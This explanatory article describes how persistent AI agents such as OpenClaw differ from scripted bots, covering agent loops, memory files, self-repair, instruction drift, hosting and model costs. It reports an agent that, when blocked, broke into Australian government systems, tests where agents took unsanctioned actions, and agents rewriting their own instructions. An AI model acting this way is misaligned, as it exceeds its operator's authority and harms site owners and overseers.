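# Persistent AI agents that run unattended, and how they differ from scripted bots

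## What is the difference between a scripted bot and a persistent AI agent?

A bot is a program that does things on the internet without a person operating it click by click. Search engines use bots to index pages, shops use them to watch competitors' prices, and criminals use them to send spam or try out stolen passwords. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that bots make up between 30% and 50% of all web traffic. For most of the web's history, these programs followed rules that a person had written in advance. Since 2023, there has also been software that uses a language model, an AI system that produces text, to pick its next action while it is running.

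Some AI agents do one job and stop. Persistent agents stay on a rented server or a home computer for weeks and start work by themselves, with little attention from whoever set them up. OpenClaw, a free program for running persistent agents, had more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026, five months after its first code appeared there, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Only five projects on the site had more stars, though stars measure interest more than use.

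### Scripted bots

A scripted bot acts automatically by following rules its author wrote in advance. A simple example is a scheduled scraper, which runs every hour or every night to download a web page and copy certain items from it. Its rules specify where to find each item in the page's code, such as the last cell in the third row of the second table. *Web Price Extraction* (Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo, 2026), a review of the field, reports that even experienced developers typically need several days to write and test one scraper that talks directly to a site's server. When the site changes, the programmer has to rewrite the rules.

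A social media bot that posts from templates works on the same principle. For an account that announces earthquakes, the author writes a sentence with blanks for the place and magnitude, and a data feed from a seismological service fills them in. If the service sends out a test record by mistake, the bot posts that too, and the owner deletes the post and adds a rule to skip test records. Sometimes the platform's staff suspend the account before the owner acts.

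A botnet is a network of machines infected with the same malicious program, which waits for commands from a controller. The program's author decided what commands it can carry out, such as sending spam or flooding a website with traffic, and the controller decides when to issue them and against whom. The owners of the infected machines usually don't know about it. When someone cleans an infected machine, the controller infects others. Each machine can only carry out this fixed set of commands, even though thousands of them acting at once can look like an autonomous system.

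Simple scripted bots only request a page's raw code. Others use tools such as Selenium or Playwright to click, scroll and fill in forms in a real web browser, which makes them harder to tell from human visitors. They are still scripted, because a person specified their actions in advance.

### What the language model adds

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a chunk of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction. On its own, it can only produce text.

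An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: plan, act on the environment, and observe the outcome. Ordinary software sends the model a task, a list of tools (such as a browser, a command line or an email account) and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with a request to use one of the tools, for instance to open a web page. The software opens the page, adds it to the record and sends the record back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

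The agent framework is the software around the model. It stores memory, runs the tools and determines when to call the model. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* divides a run into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. Only inference takes place in the language model. The rest is conventional code, often on a different machine. So when engineers write that an agent "chose" or "decided" something, they mean that the model's output named an action and the framework carried it out. As Reid and colleagues point out, these words don't imply human-like intent.

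The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent and keeps it running. The operator gives the agent a task and the resources to do it. For an OpenClaw agent, those resources include a paid key to a language model, passwords or other credentials for the accounts it will use, and access to local files.

The difference between a scripted bot and a persistent AI agent is whether code written in advance or an AI model chooses the next step. Both can run in a loop, as plenty of older software does. A thermostat, for example, measures, acts and measures again. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes the same distinction. It uses "workflow" for a system in which code written in advance determines the path, even if a language model does some of the work along it, and "agent" for one in which the model directs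 the process itself.

### Persistence and autonomy

People often confuse persistence with autonomy when they talk about agents. Persistence means that the software stays active for days or months and starts work without a person launching it each time. Autonomy means that it chooses its own steps.

The distinction is older than language models. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared existing definitions of "agent" and listed the properties agents can have, with separate entries for "temporally continuous" and "flexible" (meaning that the actions are not scripted). They required every agent to be continuous but not flexible. A thermostat therefore qualified as an agent, and a payroll program did not, partly because it runs once and then stops until it is called again. Current usage is nearly the reverse. A program now counts as an agent if a language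 model chooses its steps, and running continuously is optional.

Franklin and Graesser's continuity test is also stricter than the one most people would apply today. A payroll program that a timer starts each month would probably still fail it, but the program is persistent in the sense used here because nobody has to remember to run it. Persistent agents are also inactive most of the time, until a timer or an incoming message starts them.

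A nightly backup script and a botnet are persistent but not autonomous. A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, given a single bug to fix, is autonomous while it works but does not persist afterwards. A persistent AI agent combines persistence with autonomy. OpenClaw and Hermes, two systems popular with private users, can both run this way. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) treats OpenClaw as the start of a new era in which an agent's files, logs and permissions outlast the individual task.

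Many real systems fall between scripted bots and persistent agents. For example, a script might run every night, download a company's incoming mail, use a language model to label each message as an order or a complaint, and file it by label. This system is highly persistent but has very little autonomy, because the model's output doesn't change which steps the program runs. Its autonomy would be slightly higher if the label determined which of several procedures the program followed, and much higher if the model broke the job into subtasks that nobody had listed beforehand.

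Product names are a poor guide to whether a system is a scripted bot or a persistent agent. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that most customer-facing agents were tightly limited, following a written procedure or passing a query through fixed stages. These are much closer to scripts than the word "agent" suggests. Fayolle and colleagues classify GPTBot, which collects web pages for training OpenAI's models, as a scraper of the most basic type. If a language model writes a scraper's code, the scraper is still a scripted bot when it runs, because its steps are already fixed.

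A program runs unattended, or "fire-and-forget", when no person approves or watches its individual steps. This is a separate property that depends on how the operator sets the program up. The same coding agent can pause for permission before every command or run straight through. Reid and colleagues call this "autonomy", so the word is used in both senses. Scripted bots nearly always run unattended, and few people worry about it because the author settled every step when writing the program, whereas nobody has seen an unattended agent's steps before they happen.

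### One job, two designs

Suppose a small manufacturer buys steel brackets from one supplier and wants to know when the price on the supplier's web page changes.

For the scripted version, a programmer studies the page and writes rules for finding the price. Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo describe one such system, which Vu and Nguyen designed for Vietnamese shopping sites. It finds every number on the page, keeps those with the word "Price" or a currency sign beside them, discards any that follow the words "Old price", and picks the candidate closest to the product's name in the page's structure. A timer starts the bracket script each morning. The script compares the price it finds with the one it saved the day before and sends an email if they differ.

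For the agent version, the operator connects a framework to a language model and writes an instruction in plain English: "Check the price of the 40 mm bracket on this page every morning and message me if it has changed." Nobody specifies where on the page the price is. The framework starts the agent on a timer and gives the model its notes, which include yesterday's price. The model requests the page, then outputs either a request to send a message or a note that nothing has changed.

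Now suppose the supplier redesigns the page. According to *Co-Scraper* (2026), inserting an element or renaming a label in the page's code can be enough to invalidate a scraper's rules. The script may find nothing, which is easy to notice if the programmer included an alarm. Or it may pick up the price of the 50 mm bracket and report a change that never happened. Inconsistent page designs cause the same problem even without a redesign. Vu and Nguyen's system handled 743 of 792 product pages on one shop's site but only 416 of 711 on another's. Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo attribute this to the second shop using different page templates for different products.

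Scripts can be less fragile than this. Ringer, a tool that records a person's clicks in a browser and replays them, recognises a button or a price by scoring more than a hundred of its features, so it can still find the item if any one of them changes. Its developers replayed 24 working scripts over three weeks. On every test date, 20 of them succeeded at least once, and only two broke and stayed broken.

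The agent should cope with a redesign more easily, since the model reads the page afresh each morning, but the evidence for this is indirect. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang, 2026) tested how well a beginner could do with scripts written with a language model's help and with two ready-made agents, on 35 sites with three runs each. On pages with complicated layouts, scripts using the popular tool BeautifulSoup succeeded 80% of the time, and scripts using another tool, Scrapy, 20%. Simular.ai, an agent that operates a real browser, succeeded 100% of the time, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57%. That Claude model dates from 2024 and is far behind current ones, so its score is probably a lower bound for what current models could do. However, the sample prompts ask the agents only to load a home page and confirm a title or keyword, which is easier than finding the right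 price. All the runs also took place within 72 hours, so the test did not measure how either design copes with a redesign months later.

Agents also make different kinds of mistakes from scripts. Language models sometimes fabricate answers, and small changes in the wording of an instruction can change the result. The agent might report a believable price that appears nowhere on the page, then get it right the next day. A broken script tends to repeat the same mistake, which makes it easier to trace.

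Next, the supplier puts its prices behind a login. The script receives a sign-in form instead of the price, and fails. The programmer can add steps that enter a stored password, but a code sent by email or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) will generally stop it again. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' test, the beginner's scripts could not handle logins at all, though the researchers had left out the browser-driving tools an expert would use. The agents had usernames and passwords for test accounts. Simular.ai completed 63% of the simple logins and 70% of the logins that also required an emailed code, while the Claude agent completed 20% and 12%. Neither got past more than 10% of the CAPTCHAs.

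A price script that meets a login page can't look for a way past it, because nobody wrote code for that, but an agent can. What the agent should do there depends partly on its operator. OpenClaw's *Browser login* recommends that the person sign in by hand and leave the browser session for the agent to use, because automated logins often set off a site's defences and can lock the account. It also allows the agent to fill in credentials that the owner has supplied for an authorised task. If the operator has done neither, the agent should ask for help, and it may well do so. But agents sometimes try to get past the block instead. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending ran into blocks on an Australian government website, broke into the country's Medicare statistics service and reached three other government systems, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins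 with something a human hands it'*. The article also reports that in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions against the outside world in 10 of 122 runs, some of them after a faulty set-up had made the task impossible as intended. Those runs tested hacking skill, so the rate is little guide to how often a price-watching agent would do the same.

Finally, the supplier leaves the main price at €40 and adds a footnote: from January, a 6% energy surcharge applies. This is the worst case for the script. It finds €40, compares it with €40 and sends no alert, and no failure alarm goes off because nothing has failed by its rules. A programmer could add a rule about surcharges, much as Vu and Nguyen added one for old prices, but only after thinking of them. The agent reads the footnote as part of the page's text, and a current model would very probably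 connect it to the price, though it is less certain to do so every morning. An operator who cares about surcharges would do well to mention them in the instruction, which is a small step back towards writing rules.

A script is still the better choice for a single stable page. On simple pages in Bhardwaj and colleagues' test, scripts finished in under two seconds and agents took 10 to 20. An agent's operator also usually pays the company that provides the model for each reading. Part of the delay comes from running a full browser, so a script that uses one is slow as well. Anthropic itself advises using the simplest design that works. Here that might be a script that checks the page every morning and calls a language model only when its rule finds nothing or the text around the price has changed. With two hundred suppliers, each with its own page design and footnotes, the days of programming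 add up and an agent starts to look cheaper.

| | Scripted bot | Persistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The author writes every step in advance | The operator writes a goal and some limits; the model picks the steps as it goes |
| Memory | Whatever items the author chose to save, such as yesterday's price | Notes and records that the framework gives back to the model at each wake |
| Failure | Stops, or repeats one mistake until someone changes the rule | Often finds another way; may return a believable wrong answer or take a step the operator would have refused |
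| Running cost | Little beyond the machine | The machine, plus model use at each wake |
| Need for a person | A programmer to write the rules and repair them | An operator to supply accounts, set limits and check results |

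## How does an agent keep working when nobody is attending to it?

The agent that checks bracket prices every morning runs for perhaps half a minute a day. The rest of the time, it consists only of a folder of text files and an ordinary program with a timer. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers who host agents with the company, describes agents in general as existing continuously but running intermittently. Whether an agent keeps working depends on what starts each run and what that run saves for the next.

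### One wake from start to finish

OpenClaw's permanently running part is the Gateway, a program that receives messages, keeps the schedule and runs the tools. It contains no language model. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the Gateway stores its schedule in a database on disk, so the schedule survives a restart, but scheduled jobs don't run while the Gateway is off. When it comes back, it catches up on the recurring jobs it missed, unless the operator has set it to skip them.

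A timer, a message or some other event can wake the agent. The operator can schedule a job to run once, at a fixed interval or by a calendar rule, such as every weekday at seven. A chat message from the owner also wakes the agent, as does a webhook, which is a request that another service sends to a set address when something happens. OpenClaw's *Automations* lists new mail in a Gmail inbox as a trigger, so the manufacturer's agent could sleep until the supplier emails a new price list. The Gateway can also run a fixed command on schedule and send the owner its output without using the model, which amounts to a scripted bot inside an agent framework.

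The heartbeat covers work that has no obvious trigger, such as noticing that an email has gone unanswered. In the older design, described in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a timer woke the agent every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic accounts, and the framework prompted the model to read a short checklist. The developers retired this separate mechanism in the second half of 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation now gets an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes by default. The job has a private note, called its "scratch", in place of the checklist. If someone has deliberately emptied the scratch, the Gateway skips the run without calling the model.

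When something wakes the agent, the framework assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive. Much of it comes from plain text files in the agent's folder. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and *Memory overview* list these files.

| File | What it holds | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use the other files | Every session |
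| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences and current projects | Start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Start of a session |
| Daily notes, one file per date | Details and observations from that day | Today's and yesterday's after a reset; older ones when the agent searches for them |
| Job scratch | Short notes for one scheduled job | Each run of that job |

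These files share limited space. By default, an earlier version of OpenClaw passed the model at most 20,000 characters of any one file and 60,000 of all the start-up files together. The framework cuts anything beyond the limit from the model's copy and leaves the file intact. A scheduled job can either continue an existing conversation or start a new session, where the model sees the files and the job's instruction but none of the earlier discussion.

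The model then decides whether there is anything to do, and usually there isn't. In that case, OpenClaw's instructions tell it to reply NO_REPLY, and the Gateway sends the owner nothing. A model can only respond by producing text, so without a standard way to say that nothing needs doing, an agent that wakes every half hour would probably find something to report every half hour. The older heartbeat prompt also told the model not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", which suggests that agents had been doing so.

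If there is work to do, the agent starts a loop of tool calls, much as it would with a person present, except that nobody can answer its questions. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* sets out an "unattended run contract" that requires the final reply to be the finished result, not a plan or a request for input. If the model's first reply is only something like "on it" and no work is still under way, the Gateway prompts it once more for the actual result. The Gateway aborts a detached scheduled run after 60 minutes unless the operator sets another limit.

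Before it finishes, the agent writes down what it will need the next time it wakes. For the brackets, it would save today's price in the job's scratch and perhaps add a line to the daily notes that the supplier's site was slow. The Gateway keeps its own history of runs regardless of what the agent writes. OpenClaw also runs a scheduled background process called dreaming, which scores recent notes by how often they have proved useful and in how many different searches, then moves the highest-scoring ones into MEMORY.md.

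Then the agent goes idle again. The Gateway tries to close any browser tabs that a detached run opened. On Cloudflare's platform, the agent's program also shuts down after roughly 70 to 140 seconds without activity. It loses everything held only in working memory, including running timers and half-finished downloads, but saved data and schedules survive. An agent waiting for a 20-minute job on another service therefore saves the job's number and shuts down, and the service's reply restarts it.

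### Why the continuity is in the files

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Training fixes those numbers, and ordinary use does not change them. Each call starts from the same numbers plus whatever text the framework supplies, so nothing carries over in the model from one call to the next, even within a single run. After every tool call, the framework has to supply the record so far again. (Model providers often temporarily cache text they have already processed, but that only saves computing.) A chatbot seems to recall your last message because its software sends that message back to the model along with the new one.

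According to OpenClaw's account of its memory files, the model remembers only what the agent saves to disk. An operator can therefore copy the folder to another computer, or connect a different model, and the agent carries on from the same notes. But if someone changes yesterday's price in the notes from €40 to €38, the agent will send a false alert this morning, because the model has no memory of its own to compare with the file. OpenClaw partly guards against this by refusing to load memory files automatically if its records show that they came from an untrusted source.

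Files can also help an agent resume work after a long wait, such as when it has asked three suppliers for quotes and the last answer arrives four days later. Cloudflare gives three ways to resume. The framework can send the model the entire conversation again, which is simple but makes the model process all of it a second time. The agent can save a short summary before it sleeps, covering what it was waiting for and what to do with the answer. Or it can keep a written plan with the status of each step, so that the model can see on waking that it is on step three of seven and that the result for step three has just come in. Cloudflare considers the plan the most robust for long-running work. A person can also inspect the plan.

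### Repairing its own work

An agent's loop can continue after an error that would stop a script, because the error message comes back as the result of the tool call and the model processes it like any other text. If a software library is missing, the model's next output is likely to be a command that installs it. If a page won't open in the browser, the agent can request its raw code from the command line. The same loop handles both ordinary work and failures, so the agent needs no special repair mechanism, but this works only if the model's next guess is good.

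The Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several OpenClaw agents on rented servers. The lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how a restart wiped out libraries that the agents' browser needed. The agents worked out which ones were missing, reinstalled them and wrote a start-up script to keep the problem from recurring. When their email connection crashed, they signed in again and updated the settings at three in the morning, without anyone asking. These anecdotes come from an enthusiastic page, apparently written by an agent, that gives no count of failed repairs. Such initiative can also be unwelcome, as when one of the agents, Mira, began by emailing everyone in the lab until somebody told it to stop.

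OpenClaw agents can save a repair as a skill, a text file with instructions for one kind of task, so that later sessions can load it instead of working out the repair again. OpenClaw's *Self-learning* describes two main routes. In the first, the agent can save a procedure itself straight after difficult work, or correct a skill mid-task if it turns out to be wrong. The second is a background review, which starts after the model has gone through ten rounds in a conversation and the agent has then been idle for 30 seconds. The framework sends the model a copy of the conversation and prompts it to look for any lesson worth keeping. During the review, the model can use only the tool for editing skills. Each review makes at most one change, and most make none.

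Background reviews skip scheduled runs and heartbeats, so an agent running unattended overnight keeps a new procedure only if it saves it during the run. Corrections from people remain an important way for an OpenClaw agent to learn.

### Programs that a model writes and then repairs

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) takes self-repair further, with a system for homes, laboratories and factories that is meant to monitor a camera or a power meter for months and recover from its own bugs. The user types a request, and a language model writes a Python program to fulfil it. The program then runs without the model, reacting to messages from sensors or other programs, and the model is called again when the program breaks. The paper calls these programs agents, but by the definition used here, many of them are closer to scripted bots that a language model repairs.

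A supervisor, a piece of conventional code, restarts any program that crashes and restores its saved data while the others keep running. If the program keeps crashing, the supervisor waits longer between restarts, up to an hour, but never stops trying, on the reasoning that most outages end and an abandoned program would stay down until somebody noticed. A restart can't fix a bug, so when the same program keeps producing errors, the framework sends its code and the error report to the model. The model returns a corrected version, which the framework saves for future restarts. Code that will not compile goes to the user instead.

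The published test is one unedited recording, made with a laptop, its webcam, a lamp and a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer. The researchers asked for one program that switches on the lamp when the camera sees a person, and then a second that counts the detections and divides the count by zero once it reaches ten, which makes a program fail. At ten, the counter failed three times in four seconds. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, rewrote it. The count continued to 11 and 12 without resetting, and the lamp kept working throughout. Finally, the researchers moved the counter to the Raspberry Pi, where it continued from the same number. The demonstration took under four minutes and cost $0.13 in model use.

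The demonstration neatly shows that a program can keep its data through a rewrite, but it is thin evidence about repair. The researchers planted the fault, and division by zero is about as easy to fix as faults get, since the error report identifies the problem and the line. They acknowledge that they have not measured how often repairs succeed across models or kinds of fault. Yet they conclude that this kind of supervision makes model-written code "safe enough to run unattended", which a single four-minute run can't support. Their own account of the security check also undercuts that conclusion, because the check blocks a list of dangerous commands but a program can still delete files by a method that isn't on the list. They offer a separate, isolated machine for code that needs containing.

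A repair can keep a program running but change what it does. The repaired counter no longer divides by zero, although the user had asked it to. As Kasnesis and colleagues put it, "A repair restores liveness, not intent." This is harmless in the demonstration. But suppose the bracket script breaks when the supplier redesigns its page, and a model rewrites it until the error goes away. Every morning the new version could read the price of the 50 mm bracket, which is the wrong one, and the supervisor would detect no fault.

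### What goes wrong over weeks

An agent that runs a check every half hour wakes 48 times a day, or 1,440 times in a 30-day month. Assuming for illustration that one wake in a thousand goes wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad wake in that month is about three in four. Long runs are hard because a fault may also outlast the wake that caused it.

Repeated errors are the easiest failures to contain because conventional code can count them. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* lists waits of 30 seconds, then one, five, 15 and 60 minutes between attempts when a recurring job keeps failing. After repeated errors, the Gateway switches the job off and notifies the owner. Because the Gateway sends the notice, this works even if the model or its provider has failed. But a successful run resets the counter to zero, and the Gateway counts a run as successful even if it ends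 with a believable but wrong price.

Repeated actions are harder to prevent. If an agent orders brackets and the machine crashes before recording the order, the agent's notes will still show low stock when it next wakes, and it may order again. OpenClaw handles this problem for messages by recording each attempt before sending. If a crash interrupts the attempt, a one-time job stays switched off, with its delivery marked as unknown, until someone checks. This safeguard doesn't cover other actions, such as placing an order, so careful operators look for shops and services that accept a reference number with each request and ignore duplicates.

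An agent loses context because its model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. According to Cloudflare, a conversation that goes on for three months will exhaust it. Frameworks therefore replace older parts of a conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Before compaction, OpenClaw by default runs a silent extra turn in which the agent can save important facts to its notes. Anything the agent doesn't save then stays in its context only if the summary includes it. Losing a price from March matters little, but losing a remark that nobody should contact the second supplier before the contract ends could lead the agent to contact that supplier too early. OpenClaw advises recording such restrictions with their expiry date and the name of whoever set them. It also warns that a note can't enforce anything, and directs operators to approval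 settings for hard limits.

An unattended agent can also lose access to accounts when login sessions expire, banks and shops ask for a fresh code, or owners change their passwords. For certain connected apps, OpenClaw makes a scheduled job fail with a message about how to restore access, and never lets it fall back on a different or broader set of credentials. The agents at the Bau Lab tried to fix an expired email login themselves. Whether an agent can do this depends mostly on whether it can reach the password. If it can't, the work stops until the person comes back, possibly weeks later.

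#### Instruction drift

The slowest fault to develop arises because the agent can edit the files it later follows as instructions. Suppose the supplier's page fails to load one morning, and the agent finds the price at a reseller instead. It saves a skill for using the reseller whenever the supplier's page is unavailable. A later run finds the page slow, applies the skill, and adds a note that the reseller is faster. After another month the agent checks only the reseller, whose prices are a week out of date. No single edit was outrageous and each run followed its instructions, but the owner never asked for a reseller's price. This is instruction drift. It happens because the model knows the original request only through the text it is given, and earlier runs have rewritten some of that text.

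OpenClaw's developers saw the risk early on. In June 2026, they introduced a review step for skills because a bad answer is easy to ignore, whereas a bad skill can become part of how the agent does all its later work. In OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, a new skill originally remained an inactive draft until someone approved it. By default, OpenClaw now applies learned changes immediately and lets the owner undo them, though an operator can still have the background reviews produce drafts. Dreaming, which used to be off by default, is now on by default.

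The automatic version has sensible restraints. Reviews are supposed to ignore passing failures and one-off tasks, which should exclude the reseller lesson, and the dreaming process keeps material from untrusted sources out of long-term memory. The framework archives learned skills that go unused for 30 days. However, the model probably decides what counts as a passing failure, and it can be wrong. OpenClaw shows notices of skill changes in its control panel, but chat notifications are off by default, so an owner who talks to the agent only by phone may never see one. Comparing the current files with a saved copy of the original instruction every month or so would catch most of these problems.

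### Agents without a task

An agent that runs out of work has to decide what to do next, much as it has to fill the gaps in a vague instruction. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task, told them they could do what they wanted, and let each one run for ten cycles. Each cycle ended with a private note that became the starting point for the next. The agents could save and search their own records and message a human operator, who wrote only in reply. They could not run code or act on the outside world. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google did three runs each.

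None of the agents idled. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One running on OpenAI's o3 designed a new variant of an algorithm inspired by ant colonies, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by going through the code step by step. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be a message to the operator, then opened its own notes instead and recorded the failed prediction as a discovery. In the remaining seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. Szeider attributes this to the human writing in the training data, not to self-awareness.

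The choice depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 became projects, all three with Claude Opus 4.1 became philosophy, and Grok 4 did something different each time. The models also varied in how often they messaged the operator, from an average of 0.7 times per run for o3 to 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only three runs per model, these are rough tendencies, and all six models are now well behind the best. Still, they suggest that switching a persistent agent to another model may change what it does with an unclear instruction, even if every file stays the same.

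Szeider's prompt may also have made the agents busier than they would otherwise have been. It described each one as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose actively what to explore, which left little room for doing nothing. An OpenClaw agent, by contrast, can answer its half-hourly check with NO_REPLY. No agent in the experiment asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running past the end of its session. The lack of requests is mildly informative, since any agent could have asked the operator. The lack of attempts to keep running is less informative, because the agents had no tools for it. Szeider also cautions that ten cycles may be too few to show how behaviour changes over time. A persistent agent that wakes every 30 minutes completes ten cycles in five hours, far too little time for a habit written into its own files to develop.

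## Where do these agents run, and what do they cost?

An agent that wakes every half hour for months needs a machine that stays on. The machine can be very small because OpenClaw's Gateway does not run the model itself. It usually connects over the internet to a model running in the provider's data centre.

OpenClaw's guide *Raspberry Pi* describes how to run an agent on the Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. This requires at least one processor core, 1 GB of memory and 500 MB of disk space. The guide calls the Pi "just the gateway" and warns against running the model on it, because even small models are too slow there. Yan, Li and Liu (2026), in *AgentDecarbonizer*, ran 60 OpenClaw tasks from a Mac mini with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the remote model. They left the Mac out of their estimate of the tasks' carbon emissions because its share was so small.

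### Four arrangements

A laptop is a poor host because the agent stops whenever the owner closes the lid. A Raspberry Pi left plugged in avoids that for a one-time cost of $35 to $80, and OpenClaw estimates about 30 minutes for set-up. The agent still stops if the power or home internet fails, and the memory cards that Pis normally use wear out. People who don't want to assemble anything can buy a box with OpenClaw already installed. New Atlas' *Autonomous Intern review* covers one, a Raspberry Pi 5 in a pyramid-shaped case, which the reviewer had running in ten minutes. Ten minutes later, the reviewer had disabled it by trying to take full control of the Pi, and it would not go back online. The reviewer guesses that the box has to check in with the manufacturer's servers, which would mean that it depends on the company even though it runs in the owner's home.

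A rented virtual server is a slice of a computer in a data centre that the customer controls as if it were a whole machine. Small ones cost about $5 to $10 a month. *My colleague Hermes*, a post on the hosting company OVHcloud's blog, quotes under £5 a month before tax for two processor cores, 4 GB of memory and 40 GB of storage. OpenClaw lists a free tier at Oracle. OVHcloud says set-up takes ten minutes with a prepared script, which is realistic only for someone who already has the accounts and is used to a command line. DigitalOcean, a rival host, offers a one-click installation. Once set up, the server runs even when the owner's laptop is off, and the operating system can restart the Gateway within seconds of a crash.

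A customer's conversations and keys sit on a disk in the host's data centre, although according to OVHcloud's post the host does not hold them. Whoever runs the physical machine can technically copy that disk. The host also has the customer's payment details and can see which addresses the server connects to. A separate server does protect the operator's own files, and TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* recommends one because OpenClaw can by default read and change any file on the machine where it runs.

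On a managed cloud service, the provider maintains the machine, restarts the agent, and often charges only for the time the agent is active. An agent on Cloudflare uses no computing while it sleeps. If 10,000 agents each work 1% of the time, about 100 are active at any moment, and Cloudflare compares that with running 10,000 always-on servers. The comparison exaggerates the saving, since many light agents can share one rented server. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $0.08 per hour for agents that the company hosts, with no hourly charge while they are idle. An agent that wakes every half hour for 30 seconds runs for 12 hours a month, so its hosting costs 96 cents.

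Cloudflare's service is for developers who write the agent's code themselves, while OVHcloud also sells ready-made hosting for Hermes. Both platforms store the agent's data. If Anthropic hosts an agent that runs on Claude, one company handles both the agent's files and its model calls.

In the fourth arrangement, the model also runs on the operator's hardware. This requires an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers learned in training so that anyone with a large enough machine can run it.

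| Arrangement | Set-up | Uptime | Who else can see the activity | Cost before model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer or Raspberry Pi | About 30 minutes for a Pi | Depends on household power and internet; a laptop stops when it sleeps | The model provider sees all text sent to the model | $35 to $80 once for a Pi, plus electricity |
| Rented virtual server | From one click to an afternoon | Runs all day; the operator handles updates and faults | The model provider; the host sees connections and could copy the disk | About $5 to $10 a month |
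| Managed cloud service | Quick for a ready-made agent, programming for a custom one | The platform wakes and restarts the agent | The model provider; the host stores the agent's data | Often under $1 a month for a light agent |
| Open-weight model on own hardware | Longest, because the operator also chooses and tunes a model | Depends on the operator's own machine | No model provider | From the price of a good laptop to over $30,000 |

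In the first three arrangements, the model provider receives every instruction, note and web page that the agent processes. TechRadar points out that a local model avoids this. Most agents would still send some data outside the operator's own environment, so TechRadar's conclusion that everything stays there is too strong. Messages between the owner and the agent on Telegram, for example, pass through Telegram's servers, and the websites the agent visits receive its requests.

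### What every agent depends on

Wherever it runs, a persistent agent needs five things, and it stops or loses much of its usefulness if one of them lapses.

- **A machine** that holds the agent's files and runs the framework. For a hosted agent, this also means a hosting account in good standing.
- **Model access**, which is either a key or subscription from a model provider or a model on the operator's own hardware. The New Atlas reviewer connected the box to a large model that was free for about a month. OpenClaw lets the operator name fallback models in case the first is unavailable.
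- **Credentials**, meaning the passwords, login sessions and access codes that the agent presents to other services. A copy usually sits on the same machine as the framework.
- **Accounts** with those services, such as a chat account through which the owner reaches the agent, a mailbox or a shop login. An account can disappear while the credentials for it remain on the disk, for instance when a platform suspends it.
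- **Payment** for the machine and the model. OVHcloud's script won't order a server without a payment method on file. Someone nearly always pays for a remote model, although with stolen access it is the victim.

A scripted bot needs most of the same things except model access, and it usually costs a small, fixed amount to run. An agent's model bill depends on how much the agent does.

### The cost of waking up

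An agent's monthly cost has a fixed part, the server, and a part that grows each time the model runs:

monthly cost = server + wakes × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Input tokens are all the text the model receives, and output tokens are what it writes, including any reasoning before the answer. Suppose an agent wakes every half hour, receives 20,000 tokens and writes 500 before concluding that nothing needs doing. At an illustrative $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the input costs 2 cents and the output a quarter of a cent, so each wake costs 2.25 cents. At 48 wakes a day, the agent costs $1.08 a day, or about $32 a month, which is several times the cost of a small server.

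The illustrative prices of $1 and $5 are what Anthropic charged in October 2026 for Haiku 4.5, its small, fast model. Larger models cost two to ten times as much. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives prices of $0.11 and $0.55 for GPT-6-Luna, a small OpenAI model, through Amazon's cloud. On that model, the same wakes would cost $3.56 a month.

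The cost depends as much on the amount of text processed as on the price per token. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens if it carries the whole main conversation, and 2,000 to 5,000 if it runs in a fresh session. At Haiku prices, the first costs about $148 a month and the second $6 to $11. Carrying the whole conversation was the default, so operators who never changed the settings paid the higher amount, even though the agent mostly had nothing to do.

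### The cost of working

When a wake finds work, the cost rises quickly, because the operator pays for the whole record again after every tool call. Suppose a job takes 40 model calls. The first receives 20,000 tokens, and each later one receives 1,500 more than the call before, such as part of a web page and the model's own last request. The total input is:

40 × 20,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 800,000 + 1,170,000 = 1,970,000 tokens

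At $1 per million input tokens, a job of 40 calls that reads 1.97 million tokens costs $1.97, and 40 replies of 500 tokens add 10 cents. The record never exceeds 78,500 tokens, but the operator pays for about 25 times that many because the model rereads most of it on each call. For the same reason, doubling the job to 80 calls would more than triple the input, to 6.34 million tokens.

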